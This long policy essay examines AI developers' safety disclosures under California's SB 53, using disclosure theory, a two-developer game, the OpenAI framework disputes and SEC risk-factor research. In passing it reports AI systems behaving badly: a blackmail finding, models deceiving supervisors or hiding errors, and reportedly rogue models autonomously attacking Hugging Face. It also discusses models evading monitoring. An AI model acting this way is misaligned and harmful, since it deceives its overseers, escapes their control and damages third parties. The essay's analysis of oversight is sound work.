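Both results depend on conditions that AI disclosure often fails to meet. A customer who reads about four reassuring tests has no reason to suspect the developer of hiding eight others if she doesn't know it ran them. Grossman also limited his argument to claims that outsiders can check with almost no effort or expense. Anyone can count apples, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor is too vague to verify. A rate of deception on a published test is nearly as easy to check as a count of apples,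 whereas "we evaluate our models rigorously" is as vague as the doctor's claim.

### Why developers stay silent anyway

Later research found several reasons why companies can stay silent without customers assuming the worst. To compare them, this section uses an invented example in which every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and customers pay one unit more for each point they expect. Under the 1981 assumptions, every developer scoring above 0 would publish its score.

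*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) explains Robert Verrecchia's 1983 result that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose only results above a threshold, and a higher cost raises that threshold. Suppose publishing a score costs a developer 10 units in bad press and legal risk, and developers with scores below 20 stay silent. Customers infer this and value a silent developer at 10, the average of the hidden scores. A developer with a score of exactly 20 gets 10 whether it publishes and bears the cost or stays silent. If the cost doubles, developers with scores below 40 stay silent. Customers still value silent developers correctly on average, but they can't distinguish one with a score of 5 from one with a score of 35.

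Richarson also describes Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts a firm more. This supports using standard tests with clear results, which would make a missing result look worse.

Another reason is that outsiders may not know whether the company has any news to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but not change its future earnings. If investors think a manager may know nothing, silence no longer proves bad news. Suppose that disclosure in the example is free again, but only half of all developers have run the test. Those with scores below about 41 can now stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from developers that never ran it. If 90% have run it, only those below about 24 can. A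 rule that required every developer to run the test would remove this uncertainty, but SB 53 lets each developer decide in its own framework what to test.

Readers may also be too trusting of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Players also reported what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate.

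Suppose customers in the example value a silent developer at 30. Every developer with a score below 30 then gains by staying silent. The hidden scores average 15, so customers pay twice what these models are worth to them. These developers gain from silence even if disclosure costs nothing and customers know that every developer ran the test, as long as the developers correctly guess that customers will be lenient.

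Many AI customers probably get little of the feedback that makes people more skeptical. A business that buys a model with no published deception rate seldom learns later what the rate was. But professional evaluators and journalists also read system cards, and they may be harder to fool than the average player in an experiment. Requiring a report could even make matters worse if customers who would distrust a missing report accept an empty one. The experiment tested silence, not vague text, so it doesn't show that this would happen, but it is an obvious danger of requiring a document without specifying enough of its contents.

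### A game with two developers

Even with alert customers, a developer's best choice may depend on what its rival does. In a simple game with illustrative numbers, two developers, Alder and Birch, have similar bad findings, and each must choose between a candid report and a bare filing. A candid developer gains 6 in trust. It loses 10 if its rival is not candid, but only 4 if both are, because neither then looks unusually dangerous. A bare filing yields 1 whatever the rival does.

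If both developers are candid, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. A developer that switched to a bare filing would get 1, so neither wants to switch. If both file the bare minimum, each gets 1. A developer that became candid alone would get 6 − 10 = −4, so again neither wants to switch. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

Both developers prefer the candid equilibrium, but reaching it takes a lot of trust. Alder does better by being candid only if it thinks the chance that Birch will be candid too is more than five in six (about 83%). At 80%, the 20% risk of being exposed alone still outweighs the modest gain from shared candor.

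A rule that only requires developers to file a report leaves the game unchanged, because both can comply with bare filings. If the rule also specifies what the report must contain, a bare filing breaks the law and carries an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, plus any damage to reputation). If that penalty is greater than 5, the payoff from a bare filing is below −4, so a developer does better by being candid even if the other is not, and only the candid equilibrium remains. A smaller penalty still helps a little. With an expected penalty of 3, both equilibria remain, but Alder needs only a one-in-three chance that Birch will be candid to make candor worthwhile.

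So far, a bare filer has gained nothing from its rival's embarrassment. In a real market, some of the customers who leave a candid developer will go to the competitor that published nothing alarming. Suppose that this is worth 3 to the bare filer, so that it gets 4 when its rival is candid. Each developer's payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Rival is candid | Rival files the bare minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
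| Candid report | 2 | −4 |
| Bare filing, no gain from rival's exposure | 1 | 1 |
| Bare filing, gain of 3 from rival's exposure | 4 | 1 |

Shared candor is no longer an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by filing the bare minimum instead. In the only equilibrium, both file the bare minimum and get 1, although both would get 2 if they were both candid. Mutual trust no longer helps, because even if Alder is certain that Birch will be candid, Alder does better by saying little. An expected penalty above 2 for bare-minimum filings would make shared candor an equilibrium again, and one above 5 would make it the only equilibrium.

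Developers release models repeatedly, which may weaken this result. If Alder responds to a bare filing from Birch by submitting only bare filings from then on, Birch gains 2 once and loses 1 at every later release. Both can remain candid if each values its payoff from the next release at two-thirds or more of its payoff from the current one. But this requires Alder to notice that Birch held something back, and a competent bare filing is hard to distinguish from a report on a model with little wrong with it.

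The game also treats the two developers as identical, but real developers differ. Anthropic published the blackmail result before any law required it. In the first version of the game, that makes sense only for a company that gains more than 11 in trust from candor, perhaps because its customers and staff chose it for its reputation for safety. Such a company hardly needs a law to make it candid. A company that gains only 3 prefers a bare filing even when its rival is candid, because it would get −1 from candor and 1 from a bare filing. If the least open developers are like this, a common duty to file will not change their reports. Changing them would require a duty with specified content and a real penalty.

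### Gaps in the floor

SB 53 falls between the two kinds of duty, because it requires a summary of results but appears to allow a single reassuring sentence. Its penalties are also small compared with the sales a company could lose by being candid. A company with $20 billion in revenue that lost 0.1% of its sales over a candid report would lose $20 million, twenty times the maximum fine for one violation. Publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general might worry such a company more than the fine, but only if the attorney general could persuade a court that a vague summary broke the law.

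The floor also leaves out findings that a developer does not link to catastrophic risk. These may include evidence that a model flatters users who ask for honest criticism, or that it deceives its supervisors during a routine test. The law leaves the first-mover penalty for disclosing such findings unchanged.

Some developers are also outside the rules, including smaller companies in California and, in the case of the EU Code, Meta. In his 2025 letter, Lehane predicted that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He was arguing against inconsistent state requirements, but if he is right, the level-floor argument has a problem too. A customer alarmed by an American developer's report could switch to a Chinese model whose developer had reported nothing.

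With such an outsider in the game, a strict rule can still compel Alder and Birch to be candid, but it no longer limits how much candor hurts them, because the outsider gains when they disclose bad news. They would then have good reason to lobby for a weaker rule or to interpret the existing one as narrowly as their lawyers allow.

A common rule comes closest to putting competitors on equal terms when large American developers report on biological weapons and cyberattacks. These developers mainly compete with one another, SB 53 covers both subjects, and all of them must summarize their results. If a common rule does reduce the disadvantage of disclosing bad news first, their reports on these two risks should become more candid before their reports on flattery or everyday deception do.

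## Can legal liability make developers say less?

Competition gives a developer one reason to say little about the dangers of its models. SB 53 may add another, because California's attorney general can now sue a large developer over what it has said.

Two rules create this exposure. One bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or their management of that risk, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the act. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about carrying out their frameworks. The other rule requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Each violation of either rule can cost a developer up to $1 million.

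The duty to follow one's own framework is unusual because the company writes the rule it can later be fined for breaking. The maker of K-2, the invented model from earlier examples, might promise to run a named virology test every two weeks during training and to stop if the model outscores the median expert. Or it might promise to test "at appropriate intervals" and to respond "in proportion to the risk". Suppose an engineer then skips one test to meet a deadline. The company has broken the law if it made the precise promise, but if it made the vague one, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the interval was inappropriate. Both versions cover the required topic, so the company takes on extra risk by being precise and gets no legal credit for it.

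Each precise promise in a framework adds legal risk. To use invented numbers, suppose a framework contains 20 such promises, each with a 5% chance per year of being broken by accident. If the accidents are independent, the company has a 64% chance of breaking at least one promise in a year. If vaguer wording cuts the chance for each promise to 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%. The fines would be small for a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit could also expose internal messages and lead to headlines saying that the company broke a safety law. A lawyer reviewing the draft therefore has good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

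### Findings are safer than promises

Critics of SB 53 objected when it passed that its ban on false statements makes silence the safest course, because any remark about catastrophic risk might later look false or misleading. The objection is strongest for speech that no law requires, such as interviews and blog posts. An executive who says on a podcast that the next model could help someone make a pathogen takes a legal risk that they could avoid by talking about productivity instead. Defenders of the law replied that companies already had reasons to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, and that a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm if companies also have to say something of substance.

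Before passing the ban, lawmakers softened it by exempting statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to the California State Assembly analysis. Suppose K-2's maker reports that the model answered 30% of the questions on a virology test, then discovers a scoring error and finds that the true figure was 45%. The published number was false, and the difference might well be material. If the company believed the number and had checked its scoring with ordinary care, the exception should protect it.

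The exception for honest mistakes applies to the ban on false statements, but the duty to follow the framework has no similar exception. An engineer who accidentally skips a promised test may therefore put the company at greater legal risk than one who runs the test and miscalculates the result. If developers respond to this difference, they will probably become vaguer about their plans before they become vaguer about their findings.

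No court has yet decided what counts as reasonable, so a cautious lawyer might still cut an uncertain finding. That would be a loss, because early signs of danger are usually uncertain. A developer can reduce the legal risk by stating the uncertainty. For example, saying that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability still warns readers but is hard to prove false.

A large developer must address the mandatory topics, but it can do so in general terms. Legal caution is therefore likely to produce boilerplate in the required documents, and it may keep developers from discussing these topics at all in interviews and blog posts.

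Whistleblower protections make it riskier for a company to hide what it knows. The California Legislature protected certain employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. A company that publishes a misleading account of a dangerous model therefore risks having the people who tested it report the truth. But late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

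The same protections also make precise promises riskier for a developer, because employees are usually the first to know that the company has skipped a test. Employees of a company with a vague framework can still report a serious danger, but they will find it harder to show that the company broke a promise.

Outsiders have less information. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can most easily spot a violation when two of a company's own published documents contradict each other. A developer that publishes a precise framework and a detailed system card therefore gives its critics more material to check than one that publishes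 neither.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI faced an allegation of this kind within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. In one, it completed 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

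The High cybersecurity rating brought obligations under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). These include safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI denied the allegation. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

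OpenAI based its defense on a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

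The framework's text gives OpenAI limited support. The entry that requires the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear beside it, in a description of the risk that a model able to hack and to work alone for long periods could get around OpenAI's monitoring. A separate table says that if a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. That provision would still have a purpose if a High cybersecurity rating were enough by itself, as the Midas Project argues, because it also covers models rated High for biology. The plain wording favors the Midas Project, though a court could reasonably consider the surrounding text.

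Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project argued that these could not prove the ability was absent, especially as OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence of this autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the card that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

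The card also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had the safeguards anyway. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a formal report on the safety of internal use would require.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria unclear "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it.

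The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed, so it is still unclear whether a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor when it releases a model.

Company lawyers could draw the unfortunate lesson from the dispute that disclosing less is safer. OpenAI got into trouble because its framework contained a safeguard specific enough for outsiders to look for, and because its system card openly described the limits of its monitoring. A company that had promised "appropriate safeguards" and published less about them would have been harder to accuse. But the law may have encouraged OpenAI to explain its reading at all, because claiming to follow its framework without explaining how might have looked misleading.

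### OpenAI's second framework

In the February note, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May, it published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

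The new document omits the disputed safeguard and a more important promise. Both frameworks use nearly the same words to define the most dangerous level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at this "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels.

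Other parts of the new framework are also hard to violate. OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and that it implements "appropriate" mitigations, which any rival could say too. The company's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, whereas a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, but lawyers help decide which are necessary.

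The new document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also has exploratory risk tiers for loss of control and covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. These differences suggest an innocent explanation for the second framework. OpenAI needed a text that matched the definitions in two laws, and rewriting the Preparedness Framework to fit them might have made it less useful internally.

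Whatever the motive, the division probably makes it harder for the attorney general to argue that OpenAI has failed to follow its SB 53 framework if the company breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The ban on false statements still applies. OpenAI could violate it by publishing a pledge to halt development that it never intended to keep, but probably not by making the pledge sincerely and later abandoning it.

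The pledge became relevant in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*, reported that several safety experts thought the models involved might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer her questions about whether they had. Even Johnston, who thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading, acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The wording requires unknown exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. Nolan described the framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement.

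Johnston also returned to the February dispute, asking where the safeguards were. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly say that they lacked long-range autonomy. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI may still have been right about that model, but the incident shows how quickly a developer can lose an exemption that depends on its models lacking an ability.

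OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A voluntary promise can therefore still influence what a company does. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat the same promise without public scrutiny.

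### Competition or the law?

Developers were weakening their promises before SB 53 could punish anyone for breaking them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later. OpenAI might have anticipated regulation, but a clause about rivals' releases points much more directly to competition.

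That revision also made some improvements. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credited it with correcting a "deeply confused" approach to misuse and welcomed new research categories such as long-range autonomy. A developer can make its framework clearer about some risks while promising less about others.

Comparing a developer's voluntary and legally binding documents can help show why it weakened its promises. If competition is the main pressure, the developer would likely weaken them in both, because a pledge to pause would delay it just as long in either document. If liability is the main pressure, it would likely keep precise promises in the voluntary document and remove them from the binding one.

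Anthropic's policies show signs of both pressures. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, as a separate voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers of capability. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would reflect what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law. It also argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensified.

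Two months later, Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The condition about a lead suggests that competition is the more likely cause. Fear of a fine for breaking the SB 53 framework is a poor explanation, because Anthropic had designated a different document as that framework. Keeping the documents separate may still have made the change easier, because SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material modifications to the compliance framework.

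OpenAI's frameworks fit the liability explanation better. Its promise to halt development remained in the voluntary document but was not in the one it wrote for regulators.

| Date | Change | Could California fine the developer for breaking the new text? | More likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows for releasing a critical-risk model if a rival has done so | No, SB 53 was not yet law | Competition |
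| December 2025 | Anthropic writes a separate compliance framework | Yes, from January 2026 | Law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause from its voluntary policy | Probably not, unless its statements were misleading | Competition |
| May 2026 | OpenAI writes a compliance framework without its pledge to halt development | Yes | Law |

Four changes at two companies are too few to measure either effect, and both pressures have been present since January 2026. The changes do suggest that SB 53 has influenced where developers put their promises more than whether they make them.

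The older promises may not have been worth much. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon afterward. The release violated the policy, The Information reported that autumn, citing company documents. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, had pointed out the discrepancy, and its head, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of trying to break the policy quietly. A company that can ignore a promise without legal consequences can make it as precise as it likes. If liability leads such a company to delete the promise, readers lose a specific sentence but learn something about how much the company meant it. Readers lose more when a company that would have kept a precise promise replaces it with a vague one for fear of breaching it by accident.

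### Compliance on paper

Sociologists and legal scholars have studied a related problem called symbolic compliance, in which organizations create visible signs of obeying a law without changing much of what they do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how American employers responded to civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organizations have the most room to respond symbolically when a law is ambiguous, emphasizes procedure over results and is weakly enforced. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote antidiscrimination rules, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such offices and rules as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked.

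The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made a similar argument about corporate compliance programs in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US law often treats a company more leniently if it has a code of conduct, training and internal monitoring. Krawiec found little evidence that these programs deter misconduct, and argued that they may largely be window dressing that improves a company's reputation and reduces its liability.

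SB 53 meets all three of Edelman's conditions. It leaves the level of detail open, regulates plans and reports more than outcomes, and has no routine check on whether the plans and reports are true. Its origins also resemble a pattern in her later work, in which the law takes its meaning from the practices of the organizations it regulates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state AI bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If courts then use industry practice to decide what counts as an adequate framework, developers will in effect have written the standard courts apply to them.

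Applied to AI, this research predicts that developers will publish every required document and create the corresponding committees, that lawyers will gain control over the wording, and that the documents will have little influence on decisions about models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fits the prediction about lawyers. There is not yet enough evidence to judge the prediction about influence, but it would look wrong if a developer delayed a release because a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's compliance framework, particularly if no scandal had forced the company to act.

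Fear of liability and symbolic compliance can both produce boilerplate, but enforcement would affect them differently. If developers write vaguely because they fear lawsuits, a successful suit over a precise promise would make other companies' frameworks vaguer. If they write vaguely because they expect nobody to check, the same suit might make companies take their frameworks more seriously. Both could happen at once, with companies making fewer promises but following them more carefully.

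Enforcing a minimum level of detail would avoid much of this conflict, because vague wording would then carry a legal risk too. Suppose New York's DIGIT interprets "in detail" in the RAISE Act to mean that a developer must name its tests, give its thresholds and say what it will do when a model crosses them. K-2's maker could then no longer protect itself by promising to test "at appropriate intervals". It would still have a reason to choose thresholds that its models were unlikely to cross, but outsiders could see those thresholds and object.

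## What happened when companies had to describe their risks to investors?

US securities law offers something close to a trial run for SB 53. Until 2005, listed companies could mostly choose whether to describe their risks in their annual reports. Then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, required it, so researchers could compare what companies wrote before and after.

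The SEC's rule applied to financial years ending on or after 1 December 2005. Companies had to add a section on the most significant factors that made them "speculative or risky". The SEC told them to leave out risks that could apply to any company, which is almost the same as asking whether a rival could publish the same sentence. In 2020, it began discouraging generic risks instead of banning them, but required companies to put them at the end under a separate heading and to summarize any section longer than 15 pages. The separate heading suggests that the ban had not eliminated boilerplate.

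### A reward for specific warnings

Many companies had already been publishing warnings because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave them legal protection for doing so. If a company accompanies a forecast with "meaningful" cautions, the act's safe harbor shields it from private lawsuits over the forecast if it proves wrong. The cautions have to identify important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that boilerplate would not be enough.

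Suppose K-2's maker is a listed company that forecasts $10 billion in revenue and warns that customers may cancel if the model hides errors in their accounts. They do cancel, revenue comes to $7 billion, and shareholders sue. The company can point to its warning and has a good chance of ending the case early. If it had warned only that "many factors could affect our results", a court might well refuse to protect it.

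The safe harbor doesn't protect companies from SEC enforcement. It also doesn't cover statements about past or present facts, or forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. But it does protect a forecast without warnings if shareholders can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false, so some companies can do without specific warnings.

SB 53 has no comparable reward for being specific. Fear of lawsuits can therefore make companies write either more or less, depending on whether the law treats detail as a defense or as evidence against them.

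### The same disclosure before and after the mandate

*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) examines the closest historical match to the question about SB 53. The carrot was the safe harbor, which rewarded companies that chose to publish good warnings, and the stick was the SEC's later mandate. The study compares companies at high and low risk of being sued by shareholders on how many risk factors they disclosed, how much they changed the wording from year to year, and how readable the text was.

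While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably than companies that were seldom sued. One would expect this if the safe harbor worked, because the companies most likely to be sued had the most to gain from preparing a legal defense.

After disclosure became compulsory, the two groups converged because the reluctant, low-risk companies improved, at least on these measures. That counts against the simplest version of the boilerplate prediction, in which reluctant companies comply with empty text and the early disclosers' text becomes just as empty.

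Nelson and Pritchard also tested how much investors could learn from the text about a company's actual risk, both market-wide and company-specific, but this result is harder to interpret. When disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote significantly more informative disclosures than other companies did, but the difference was no longer significant under the mandate.

The gap in informativeness between the two groups can close because the less informative group improves or because the more informative group gets worse. The low-risk companies' writing improved, which makes the first explanation more plausible. It doesn't settle the matter, because a company can rewrite its warnings every year in clear prose without telling anybody anything important. Investors may also have lost a signal. Once every company had to publish a list of dangers, they could no longer infer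 that a company felt exposed from its decision to volunteer a long, careful one.

The comparison is an imperfect experiment. The mandate reached nearly all sizable listed companies at once, which left no good control group. The financial crisis followed within three years and gave every company new risks to describe. Most importantly for SB 53, the safe harbor stayed in force after the SEC made disclosure mandatory, so the best disclosers still had their old reason to be specific.

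AI companies that began disclosing early, such as Anthropic, have no such legal reward for staying specific. Nelson and Pritchard's findings are therefore better evidence that a mandate can improve the least open companies' disclosures than that the most open companies will maintain the quality of theirs.

### What investors learned

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found evidence that the compulsory text contains information. The researchers used keyword lists to sort the risk disclosures in annual reports from the first years of the mandate into financial, legal, tax and other kinds of risk, then compared them with independent signs of how risky each company was. Riskier companies wrote more, and a company exposed to a particular kind of risk gave that kind more space. Investors also seemed to use the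 text, since a company's share price tended to fall when it disclosed more risk than they would have expected from its characteristics.

If a company's share price falls after it publishes a longer warning, that is good evidence against pure boilerplate, since investors have no reason to react to text that any company could have written. But the length of a warning can be informative even when its individual sentences aren't, just as a patient learns something when a doctor suddenly orders six tests, before any results arrive.

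*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific companies' risk factors were. It used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the risk-factor section. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors scored higher, and financial analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk. The measure is crude, because a company can mention its headquarters and the year it was founded without being candid about its risks. But it still predicted readers' behavior, which suggests that specific detail is useful to them.

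The most striking evidence comes from changes in companies' reports from one year to the next. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with the corresponding reports from the year before, using several standard measures of textual similarity. Most companies repeated most of their text, and those that changed it a lot tended to have lower profits, worse news and more bankruptcies afterward. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed least and bet against those that changed most would have earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than standard models of risk and return predict. This strategy was especially profitable when based on changes to the risk factors.

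Prices barely moved when the revised reports came out, which is why the strategy made money. Campbell and colleagues found that investors react to unexpectedly large amounts of risk disclosure, but Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that investors often miss changes they could notice only by comparing two reports. Professional investors with billions of dollars at stake left much of this public information unread for months. Readers of AI safety frameworks have less money at stake and fewer tools. If a developer removes a paragraph about monitoring from its framework, the change may tell the public something important without anybody noticing.

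Risk disclosures may also have become less useful as companies grew used to the rule. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) studied warnings about financial constraints, such as difficulty in borrowing, before and after the financial crisis. The market reacted less to these warnings in the later years. Beatty and colleagues attribute this to companies listing even immaterial risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits therefore gives companies a reason to add weak warnings as well as good ones.

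### Longer and less specific

The best evidence of boilerplate comes from *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), which measured the text of US annual reports, filed on Form 10-K, from 1996 to 2013. The median length roughly doubled, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports also became more repetitive, harder to read and more reliant on stock phrases found in many companies' filings, while specific detail made up a smaller share of the text.

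Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the reports into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for nearly all of the growth in length: fair value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New regulatory requirements explained most of that growth, which is fairly direct evidence that mandates make reports longer.

A decline in specificity does not necessarily mean that disclosure mandates reduce information. Suppose a company's risk section grows from 4,000 words to 10,000, while the share of specific words falls from 5% to 4%. The section now has 400 specific words instead of 200. A patient reader or a computer can extract more information from it, but a hurried reader may learn less. This is probably how the mandate could improve the weakest disclosers, as Nelson and Pritchard found, while making the average report more tedious.

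### Warning of what has already happened

A company can also mislead investors by describing an event as a possibility after it has happened. Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced a lawsuit over this. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its lawyers warned executives that disclosure would bring scrutiny from regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed and referred them to an annual report that described such problems as things that could happen.

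In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the shareholders' case against Alphabet to proceed. It reasoned that a warning that describes risks only as future possibilities can mislead investors if one of them has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Facebook similarly warned in its annual report for 2016 that misuse of user data could harm its business, though it had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. Facebook argued that the risk was still in the future because the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it issued the warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had taken nearly the opposite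 view in 2015, reasoning that investors don't read risk factors as reports on the present. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle separate SEC charges over the hypothetical wording, a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

K-2's maker would make the same mistake if it wrote that its models "could in rare circumstances conceal errors" after seeing K-2 do so in 12% of runs. A reader would take an observed result for speculation. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements uses language similar to securities law, so a California judge might find the Ninth Circuit's reasoning persuasive, at least if the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

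A company can be safer from shareholder lawsuits if it says nothing about a risk than if it describes the risk misleadingly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil. Macquarie had not discussed in its reports a United Nations agency's limits on sulfur in shipping fuel, which threatened that business. Its shares fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were using less storage. The Supreme Court held unanimously that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main antifraud rule, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to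 the child telling them he had dessert.

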